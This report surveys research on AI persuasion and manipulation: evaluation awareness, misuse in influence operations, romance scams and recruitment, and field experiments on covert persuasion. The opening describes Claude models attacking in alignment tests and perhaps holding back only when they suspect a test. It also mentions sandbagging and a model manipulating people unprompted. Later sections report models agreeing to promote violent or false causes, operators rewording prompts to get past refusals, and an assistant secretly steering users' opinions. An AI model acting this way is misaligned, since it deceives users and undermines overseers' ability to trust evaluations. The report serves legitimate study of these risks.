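The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. Mythos 5 raised that possibility unprompted in only 2% of runs, and identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct rather than better detection of tests.

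Test awareness would have to be very common to explain the whole improvement. If Opus 5 had the same underlying tendency as Mythos 5, and always held back when it suspected a test, it would need to suspect one in about 98% of runs to bring the rate from 60% down to 1%. That is possible, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down, but it is a strong assumption. The models also gave different reasons for holding back. Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. This suggests some real improvement, although a model that suspected a test might give the same reasons.

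Training against bad behaviour can create the same ambiguity. *The Evaluation Differential* cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training against scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, reduced covert behaviour but increased situational awareness. A model could also deliberately underperform on capability tests. The opinion experiments showed no particular sign of this, since the models argued as instructed and changed people's minds, but they weren't designed to detect it.

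Researchers can separate a model's conduct from its awareness of being tested by changing that awareness directly. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which altering internal signals linked to recognising a test changed a model's safety-related behaviour. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial systems. With an open model, they could run the missing persuasion experiment by strengthening or suppressing these signals, keeping the instructions the same, and measuring how far volunteers' opinions moved. To study manipulation that the model starts itself, they could instead give it a task that needs a volunteer's approval and count its attempts to manipulate and the approvals it wins.

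## Why persuasion is treated as a route to misuse

In misuse, a person chooses the harmful goal and the model does some of the work, unlike in the July 2026 incident, where a model started manipulating people without anyone asking it to. Persuasion is an obvious tool for misuse because so many harms depend on the victim's cooperation, such as sending money to a fraudster or agreeing to join a recruiter's cause. People committed fraud and recruited others long before LLMs existed, so a model adds to the danger only where it does part of the job better or more cheaply.

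### Influence operations

An influence operation is an attempt to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine that used Claude before the company banned the accounts. Their operators included governments, state media, marketing firms and an exiled opposition movement.

Operators mostly used Claude in place of office staff. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used it to fill about 70 fake local news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite directions for different readers. A single operator in Bangladesh used it to produce at least 300 fake news stories. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator had Claude write radio scripts, job contracts that required loyalty to Russia, and recommendations on which employees to fire. The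 operators usually supplied the message themselves, so Claude mainly increased how much they could produce.

The operations produced a lot of content but reached few readers. Anthropic rates operations on the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far content spreads. A score of one means that the content stayed within a single community on a single platform. Seven of the nine operations scored between one and three. The only score of four went to the Central African operation, whose scripts aired daily on an established FM station. Because the scale doesn't measure whether content changes anyone's mind, even a four is little evidence of persuasion.

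OpenAI's investigators found the same difficulty in reaching an audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, apparently because some of the posting accounts were more popular. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two campaigns of likely Chinese origin, one of which blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI found no evidence that either had meaningfully spread beyond the campaign's own accounts.

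OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate case, in which a campaign promoted a think tank supposedly based in Israel, with an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the think tank's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. ChatGPT wrote only the social media posts that advertised the think tank. Few people saw those posts, although the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

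These reports probably understate the problem. The companies can describe only the operations they catch, and Anthropic can't see what happens to content after it leaves Claude. Operators can also switch to other models. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to discredit Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. According to OpenAI, the user's later status reports suggest that the operation went ahead anyway, as part of an effort with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on the operators' own machines.

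Most of these operations also used static posts, which persuade less than conversations do. One exception was an operation that Anthropic links to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators had Claude study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that an AI was involved. This is much closer to the laboratory experiments, and the operators had the added advantage that the contacts already trusted the activist they thought they were talking to.

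### Fraud

Romance scams take a lot of conversation, which made them expensive to run. A China-based app studio avoided this expense by having Claude pose as people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted over 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people in about 2.36 million messages. A worker typing one message a minute for two 40-hour weeks would send 4,800, so the studio would have needed nearly 500 workers to send that many.

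Users paid for extra messages and matches on a service that advertised itself as fully human, but only about one profile in four belonged to a real person. The people it hired could make live video calls and follow users on social media when users grew suspicious. Cloned voices and faces may eventually take over some of that work.

OpenAI divides a typical scam into a "ping" that makes contact, a "zing" that stirs up emotion and a "sting" that takes the money. One scam, very likely run from Cambodia, used social media adverts to reach Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist passed them on to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT pressed them for increasingly large payments. The scammers' own messages suggest that they worked on hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify these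 figures. Another group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. It used ChatGPT most often for translation, which let it reach victims whose language its staff may not have spoken well.

Cheap conversation matters more to a fraudster than to a propagandist. Suppose an advert costs 2 cents per person and one person in 100 replies, so finding somebody to talk to costs $2. Suppose also that each conversation costs $3 with a human worker and 5 cents with a model. Switching to the model cuts the total cost per conversation from $5 to $2.05, but $2 of that is the cost of finding the person, which a cheaper model can't reduce.

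If one conversation in 500 yields $2,000, the average income is $4 per conversation. The scam loses $1 per conversation if human workers run it and earns $1.95 if the model does. Cheaper labour makes the scam profitable, even though the model is no more persuasive than the workers. If the model is more persuasive and succeeds once in 400 conversations, income rises to $5 per conversation and profit to $2.95.

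### Recruitment by extremists

An extremist recruiter may spend weeks talking to one person, and a model could have the same conversation with thousands. The evidence for this route to misuse comes mainly from tests of whether models will act as the recruiter.

Anthropic documents a related case, in which an operator aligned with the Chinese government tried to recruit informants in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units. The operator spoke no Arabic. Claude drafted the messages in the regional dialect, translated the replies and, in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert, checked the messages for mistakes. The operator also offered payment, so recruitment did not depend on the messages alone. Claude did the work of a linguist with local knowledge, which an extremist group would also find useful.

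### Political campaigning

Campaigning is legal and ordinary, and becomes misuse only when it deceives people or breaks the rules. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes how American campaigns now use models to text voters. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells such a service, compares it to a volunteer who answers within 30 seconds in any language. The bots also record what each voter cares about, and campaigns use that information to shape later messages.

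Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent AI-assisted texts to 1.1 million people, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks, or roughly 1% of recipients. Vector Political, another supplier, told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. Multiplying these rates suggests that 0.5–2% of recipients have conversations at all similar to those in the experiments. These figures come from the sellers, so they are unlikely to be too low.

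California and North Dakota require campaigns to say in the first message that the voter is talking to a virtual assistant. This lets people decline the conversation, but it may do little to protect those who continue, because participants in most of the persuasion experiments knew they were talking to an AI and their opinions still shifted. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, considers AI texting unethical even with a disclaimer. Other critics worry that a bot will give false answers, or that voters will provoke it into saying something horrific in the candidate's name.

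### Whether models agree to help

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, developed the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), the test behind *It's the Thought that Counts*. Leading models refuse nearly every direct request for help with a serious crime, but Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that many would try to persuade someone else to commit one. The topics ranged from whether cake is better than pie to kidnapping for ransom. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion on around 30% of the most harmful topics. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, it almost never refused.

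Some newer models improved and others got worse. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion at rates near zero on the most harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including requests to promote mass murder and child sexual abuse, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had attempted persuasion on 35% of the same topics. Google had started work on the problem after hearing about the first results, and a later release of Gemini 2.5 had improved by more than 50 percentage points, but the improvement did not carry over to the next model.

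The rate for Gemini 3 Pro also depended heavily on how the researchers ran it. It fell to 75% when they removed two sentences from the prompt, one presenting the task as research and the other telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. The rate was about 90% at the low reasoning setting and about 25% when the model was set to reason at length before answering. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings, so more reasoning doesn't lower the rate in every model.

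Nobody could ethically test whether these arguments would win recruits. APE also makes the harmful purpose obvious, which real operators try to avoid. The dating-app studio gave Claude instructions like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, even with users who disclosed serious illness. When Claude refused parts of a job for a Turkish firm that sold election manipulation in Malaysia, the operator reworded the requests and continued. A low APE score therefore shows that a model recognises an openly harmful request, but is weaker evidence that it would recognise a disguised one.

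### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

A model that agrees to mislead people may still fail to persuade them, and misuse would be less worrying if true claims were easier to argue for than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory. The researchers checked the theories and found that about nine in ten were false.

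| Model | Average rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Average fall when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 points | 17.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 points | 25.3 points |
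| Grok 4 | 20.9 points | 18.5 points |

The instructions allowed the models to lie in every row except the third. Arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage. Standard GPT-4o was as effective as the version without safeguards, because its safeguards rarely stopped it from promoting a conspiracy theory. The experiments had no control group, so the figures may include a little drift, but drift in one direction can't explain large shifts in both directions.

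Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its effect by about seven points when it argued for a theory, but made no significant difference when it argued against one. In 15% of the conversations, the model gave up promoting the theory, often because the accurate facts led it to argue the other side, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it kept 64% of its usual effect, or about 7.6 points. So roughly four of the seven points came from weaker arguments and three from the conversations in which it gave up. This split is approximate because the model may have given up on the least plausible theories, which would have been hard to promote anyway.

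The effect that remained seems to come largely from misleading selections of true facts, which claim-by-claim checking misses. False claims don't explain the other models' effectiveness either. When the models promoted a theory, 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's claims were false, compared with 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's, yet Claude was more persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the earlier evidence that falsehood is a by-product of persuasion.

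GPT-5.2, by contrast, complied in 21% of conversations when the researchers told it to promote a theory. It refused in 16% and argued against the theory in most of the others, and belief fell by 14 points as a result. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 97% of the time, although the version before it had almost never argued for violent crimes in FAR.AI's test. A developer that has trained a model to refuse one kind of harmful persuasion can't assume that it will refuse others.

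In some of the other results, arguing for the truth had the larger effect. When the unsafeguarded GPT-4o argued against a theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. Debunking also had much more effect on what people said they would post. The proportion who would share a post supporting their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a debunking conversation, but rose by only about 9 points when Claude and Grok promoted the theory, an increase that fell just short of statistical significance. People may be warier of repeating a doubtful claim than of privately half-believing it, which would slow the spread of an influence operation's message. However, the posts were exercises that nobody published.

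Corrections also worked. After the unsafeguarded model had promoted a theory, a second AI conversation rebutted its false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its original level. But these participants got a detailed correction within minutes, from researchers who knew exactly which false claims they had heard, and few victims of an influence operation will get the same.

### Influence held by whoever controls the models

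Campaigns and fraudsters have to pay for attention, but the owner of a popular assistant already has it because users come to the assistant with questions. The owner could change the model's instructions or training so that its answers favour a party, a product or a government. Costello and colleagues conclude that most current models would follow a designer's instruction to mislead, and would probably succeed.

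Users might not notice when an AI is misleading them. Participants' trust in AI rose after they heard arguments for a conspiracy theory. With the unsafeguarded GPT-4o, it rose more than it did among participants who heard the theory debunked. Participants rated the version of that model that argued for the theory and the version that debunked it as about equally unbiased.

Refusals offer little protection against misuse by a model's owner, since the company that trains a model to refuse can also train it to comply. The companies' threat reports wouldn't reveal this misuse either, because they cover what customers do. The concern about owners is therefore based on what they could do and how many people they reach. There is no documented example comparable to those for fraud and propaganda.

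### Google DeepMind's tests in three domains

Akbulut and colleagues based their nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro on the kinds of decisions a manipulator might target. After at least five exchanges with the model, or after reading the one-sided cards, participants rated their views again and faced two requests. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the finance studies, they had earlier divided an imaginary $1,000, or its local equivalent, between a safe fund and a risky one, and could now ask to see a financial adviser and stake real bonus money on their choice. In the health studies, they had earlier compared two food supplements, and could now ask for a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply. The groups, funds and supplements were fictional, which participants learned afterwards.

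The table shows where the model had a statistically detectable advantage over the cards.

| Domain | Strengthened a view people already leaned towards | Made opponents switch sides | Led to a petition signature or adviser request | Led people to give up or stake money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Health | No | Only when told to use manipulative cues | No | No |

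Someone who saw only the policy results would have predicted the wrong actions in finance and far too much success in health. In one health comparison, the model did worse than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safeguards on medical topics made the model duller, and participants did find it more repetitive on those topics.

Factors other than subject matter may also explain the results. Staking a bonus on an investment that might double is a different decision from donating it, and the health cards were unusually persuasive, as the first section explained. Because each of the three domains used a different task, the studies can't show which of these differences mattered. But they do show that a developer can't test a model on politics and assume the result holds for investment fraud.

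Results also differed significantly between India and either Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more willing to take action on policy and health, although fewer had strengthened their views. The comparisons pool the experimental conditions, so they can't show whether Indian participants responded more strongly to the AI or were generally more willing to sign or pay.

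Both domain and country matter for regulation, because a company that wants a single score for "manipulation" has to decide whose decisions the score represents. The studies also left out companionship and romance, where the dating-app studio found its customers.

### How companies and the EU classify the risk

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes extra precautions. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the manipulation level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026,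 still lists harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. King calls the level exploratory, which is reasonable because the results depend so much on the domain.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists other measures that cover it, including limits on political campaigning and lobbying. The company now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains.

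Persuasion is a plausible danger, and the experiments have made it measurable. It fits the other criteria less well, because propaganda and romance scams are old and the conspiracy study suggests that people can recover from false beliefs. But a correction doesn't return money to a fraud victim or undo an attack by someone a model helped recruit, so whether the harm can be reversed depends on what the persuader wanted. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided over the revision as a whole, with some praising its clearer categories and others objecting.

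Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. Akbulut and colleagues point out that both texts define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. A company testing a model before release can't observe those outcomes, so it also needs to measure attempts to manipulate.

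OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) explains how the company's practices, which are still based on its Preparedness Framework, align with the EU code and a California law. A company that follows the code has to consider manipulation even if its own framework no longer tracks it.

### Compute and modalities as warning signs

The AI Act also sets rules for which models count as posing a systemic risk. Under the version adopted in 2024, a model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can designate other models using criteria that include their number of parameters, the kinds of input and output they handle, and how many people and businesses use them.

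Compute is a poor guide to persuasiveness. By the formula in the section on scale, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, a fourteenth of the threshold. When a reward model chose its replies, it was as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A regulator who looked only at compute would miss a persuasive small model and could overestimate a large one with weak post-training.

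The threshold is defensible because it was meant to trigger risk assessment, not to measure persuasiveness. A developer knows its training compute before anyone has tested the model, and crossing the threshold requires an assessment of several risks, including manipulation. The judge that made the small model persuasive was also a large model, but anyone with a similar judge could build a strong persuader without coming near the threshold.

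The kinds of input and output a model handles are no better as a general indicator, because text alone has large persuasive effects and researchers have barely tested whether voice or video adds to them. For impersonation, though, regulators should ask whether a model can produce a convincing voice.

Of these criteria, the number of users matters most for the owner of a popular assistant, whose influence comes from reaching many people. It does not work for covert operators who run a model on their own machines, because the people in their audience are not counted as users.

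### Should persuasion count as a severe risk?

People who favour a severe-risk category can point to harms that an average hides. If a model tried to radicalise ten million people and succeeded with one in 100,000, the recruiter would gain 100 members, but no opinion experiment would detect so small an effect. Kowal and colleagues make this argument about terrorism. Their results also suggest that developers can reduce the risk, since two companies brought their models' attempts close to zero, and that progress can reverse if nobody keeps testing. A formal category commits a company to testing a model before release, instead of only investigating misuse after somebody has used it.

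The case against treating persuasion as a route to misuse rests partly on the threat reports, in which most operators struggled to find an audience, a problem that a more persuasive model would have done little to solve. Limiting persuasive ability would also remove its benefits along with its harms, because the models that talked people into conspiracy theories were about as good at talking others out of them. There is also no natural threshold at which persuasive ability becomes dangerous. An average shift of ten points on a survey may be harmless or decisive depending on the topic, the audience and how long it lasts, and changing a few words of the prompt can change the score.

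These objections are convincing against a single capability threshold modelled on those for weapons. They are much weaker against mandatory tests of what a model will agree to argue for and how honestly it argues, because the instruction to be accurate cut GPT-4o's ability to spread conspiracy theories by more than half and left its ability to correct them largely intact. Such tests can't cover operators who remove a model's safeguards, but they do cover the commercial services involved in most of the cases above.

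Fraud fits badly into either approach. Its victims lose money one at a time, so the total can become very large without any single event that would count under a framework for catastrophes. Fraud can also grow without models becoming more persuasive, since cheap conversation may be enough. The Cambodian scammers found their targets through social media adverts and collected payments through banks and digital wallets. Those businesses can interrupt a scam whichever model wrote the messages.

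## How far laboratory effects carry into ordinary life

Survey experiments start with an audience that the researchers have paid. Outside the laboratory, a persuader has to find people, get them to engage and change their views, and the change then has to last. The number of people won over is roughly

lasting changes = people contacted × share who engage × share who change their view × share of changes that last

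Most of the experiments in earlier sections estimate only the share of people who change their view. The effect in ordinary life also depends on other factors, and a low value for any of them can cancel a high share. For example, an AI that changes the minds of one in five people it talks to has very little effect if only one person in a thousand will talk to it. Whether a changed view leads to action is a separate question, because people can also act without changing their minds.

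Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that researchers have focused too much on how much a message persuades each person and too little on how many people see it. Hackenburg and colleagues, including Tappin, add that digital content varies far more in how many people see it than in how much it persuades each of them.

### Getting people to talk

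One campaign that used chatbots to text voters during the 2026 American midterms reported that 1.7% of recipients replied (CBS News, cited in Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Vector Political, which sells such bots, gave a much higher reply rate of 5–10% for its own service. One campaign may be unusual, but a campaign has less reason than a seller to exaggerate.

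People also seldom bring up politics with chatbots on their own. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about six weeks before the midterms. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found political content in 3.3% and 3.9% of conversations in two public collections and in 18.7% of a third, ShareChat. The ShareChat figure is probably high because users chose which conversations to share, and people share the interesting ones.

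A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If 0.5% of conversations are about an election, and these are spread randomly across users, someone who has 200 conversations during a campaign has a 63% chance of at least one about the election (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The real figure is probably lower, because the same politically engaged people are likely to have most of these conversations. Velez and colleagues point out that such people's attitudes also tend to be the hardest to change.

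Campaigns that use AI openly may damage their reputations. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to evaluate a description of a conversation with a campaign. People found the outreach less acceptable, and trusted the organisation less, when a chatbot would conduct it than when a person would. An openly persuasive purpose had a similar effect. Using AI did not lower people's stated willingness to take part. Since nobody had the conversation, the experiment is better evidence about reputation than about how many people would reply.

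In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated from simulations that a campaign would spend $48–74 per persuaded voter with an LLM and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. But they concluded that traditional methods were much easier to scale up. A campaign can buy more advertising whenever it has the money, but only a limited number of voters will chat with a bot. The chatbots they tested were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Newer models have been more persuasive, which would lower the cost per persuaded voter if as many people agreed to talk.

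### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when an everyday assistant argues a political case without telling its users. They built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and file uploads, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand, even though the study paid participants. For the first four weeks, they got used to the assistant by doing paid tasks such as planning trips. They could also import their preferences from the assistant they normally used.

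The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks. They paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

| Group | People | Assistant during the eight weeks | Chat in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert persuasion | 1,422 | Argued against the user's view on universal basic income when the chance arose | Neutral |
| Open persuasion | 632 | Ordinary | Argued against the user's view on universal basic income |
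| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | Neutral |

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about jobs, money and automation. They gave the assistant a hidden instruction to argue for or against UBI in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation and only where it fitted. The assistant argued against UBI with supporters and for it with opponents.

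After eight weeks, the covert group's attitudes had moved 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction (95% interval 0.000 to 0.069). A single openly persuasive conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. The effect on the share of people who would support a payment of $1,500 a month was 1 percentage point for covert persuasion (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and 21 points for the open conversation (16.9 to 24.9).

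The covert effect is statistically significant under the one-sided test the researchers had planned, which checks only for movement in the predicted direction. It would be borderline under a two-sided test. It is therefore uncertain whether the covert assistant changed attitudes at all, but the experiment rules out an effect close to that of the open conversation.

### Why the gap was so large

Both of the platform's models were persuasive in a separate test before the study. A single open conversation about universal basic income moved attitudes by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5.

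Many people in the covert group never heard the argument. The researchers had expected nearly all of them to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then gave all three groups an economics news story and a list of suggested topics, to create more openings. By the end, 60% of the covert group had had at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. Fewer heard the intended argument, because the assistant sometimes hedged instead of arguing its side. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points.

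Dividing the average effect (0.034 standard deviations) by this share (0.51) gives an estimate of about 0.07 standard deviations for the people who heard the argument because of their group. If lack of exposure were the whole explanation, this figure would be close to 0.36.

The arguments in the covert conversations were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 words from the AI in the open conversation. People in the open group answered the survey right after their conversation, while someone in the covert group might have last heard about UBI weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues separately analyzed people who'd had an opening for a UBI conversation within 24 hours of the survey, and these estimates allow a rough breakdown of the gap.

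| What the estimate covers | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| One open conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Covert argument, among people who heard one and had an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Covert argument at any time, among people who heard one | 0.07 |
| Everyone in the covert group | 0.034 |

The effect shrinks by a factor of two to two and a half with each step down the table, so the brevity of the covert arguments, the fading of their effect and the lack of exposure may have mattered about equally. The 0.14 is the least reliable figure in the table, because the researchers hadn't planned that analysis and people's choice of topic determined whether they were in that group.

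The researchers also checked whether people who heard more covert arguments changed their attitudes more. They used each person's conversations from before the experiment to predict how many chances the assistant would get to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted chances had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their attitudes didn't change more. This is only weak evidence that extra arguments make no difference, because the experiment was too small to detect the difference expected. The covert group averaged about 1.2 persuasive conversations for an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, so another 1.1 conversations should have added only about 0.03.

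A pilot on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle to persuasion. For nine days in July, a hidden instruction told the assistant to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it, which ensured that the topic came up. Their attitudes moved 0.17 standard deviations further than those of people whose assistant gave a balanced account. This effect was five times as large as the covert effect on UBI.

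A company could therefore get larger effects by raising a topic more often or arguing for longer, but its users would be more likely to notice. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the episode quickly became news. The assistant in the UBI experiment was more restrained, but people in the covert group still rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.1 standard deviations in each case. They trusted it and used it about as much as the others did, so a company might lose little business through persuasion this mild.

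Some features of the experiment probably made covert persuasion look stronger than it would be in practice. The researchers paid people to keep talking and chose an issue that comes up relatively often. Economic problems were the subject of 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.04% for abortion. Other features probably made covert persuasion look weaker. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, whereas a company could also post-train its model to persuade. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

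### How long a changed opinion lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues collected new ratings from 2,782 of the people who had talked to AI or human persuaders in their contest five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The AI kept about 14% of its original effect (interval 3% to 26%).

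Over shorter periods, more of the effect remains. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to argue for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition. The effect was 0.363 points on a five-point scale at first and 0.206 points five weeks later, so 57% remained. A video of a teacher making the same case kept 56% of its effect, so there was no sign that the effect of a conversation lasts longer than that of a video. In the social media pilot, the effect fell from 0.17 standard deviations to 0.10 after three weeks. By nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer detectable.

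Opinions seem to drift back quickly at first and more slowly later. If the effect kept shrinking by 43% every five weeks, as it did over five weeks in the immigration study, less than 1% would remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found that considerably more remained, but the comparison is rough because the two studies used different issues, models and countries.

How much the fading matters depends on how long the persuader needs the effect to last. A campaign that talks to voters the day before an election needs it to last one day, and a fraudster needs it to last until the victim has paid. An organisation that wants to change a country's views on immigration needs it to last for years.

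Repeated conversations could make up for some of the fading. Suppose each conversation adds e points, and a share r of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. After many conversations, the effect just after the latest one approaches

e ÷ (1 − r)

If each conversation adds 10 points and half the effect survives between conversations, the total approaches 20 points. If the conversations are ten months apart and only 14% survives, the total approaches 11.6 points, just 1.6 more than a single conversation adds. The formula assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which may be far too generous, since a person who has heard the best arguments may have little left to learn.

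There is little evidence on whether effects accumulate. The weekly surveys in the UBI experiment showed no build-up, but the doses were tiny. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) studied the same question for partisan media and found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last up to a week. They also found that detecting accumulation would require an unrealistic number of participants. A failure to find accumulation is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

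### From opinions to actions

In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the prompts that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, the prompt to provide information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures.

| Strategy | Extra signatures, compared with a neutral chat |
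|---|---|
| All the strategies combined, with the model free to choose among them | 23.7 pp |
| Implementation intentions (planning when and how to act) | 21.2 pp |
| Commitment escalation (moving from small commitments to larger ones) | 20.6 pp |
| Information about the issue | 16.2 pp |

Conditions in which people said they had learned a lot also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but they did not produce more signatures (−0.15). Claim density may therefore be a poor guide to whether an AI can get people to act, even though it predicts changes of opinion well.

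Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that persuasion and mobilisation are different tasks. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did and who needed prompting more than an argument. An experiment that measures only opinions would miss the effect on these supporters, which may matter most to a campaign that wants donations or turnout.

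The size of the effect also depends on what the AI asks for. After a persuasive conversation in the first experiment, participants were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave a donation with the petition's sponsor rather than switch it to another charity. They also gave the sponsor about 8 pence more of their own bonus. But when they could raise money by clicking a screen up to 100 times, they made only 2.3 more clicks, and even that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

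In the contest for donations to Save the Children, the AI raised more than professional canvassers partly because the share of people who gave was 6.0 percentage points higher and partly because the gifts were larger. When the researchers gave the same people a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on how much people donated from it. The lack of a detectable lasting effect matters less for a fundraiser than fading opinions do for a political movement, because the charity keeps the original gifts.

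Hackenburg and colleagues cite *Commercial persuasion in AI-mediated conversations* (2026), by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, as evidence that AI can also persuade people to buy things. Persuasion could be easier in shopping than in politics, because someone who asks an assistant what to buy has already raised the topic and is about to act.

### A campaign bot and a biased assistant

Combining these figures gives a rough idea of what a texting campaign could achieve. They come from different studies, so the calculation below illustrates how the steps multiply and is not a forecast.

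| Step | Rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who receive a text | | 1,000,000 |
| Voters who reply | 1.7%, from one midterm campaign | 17,000 |
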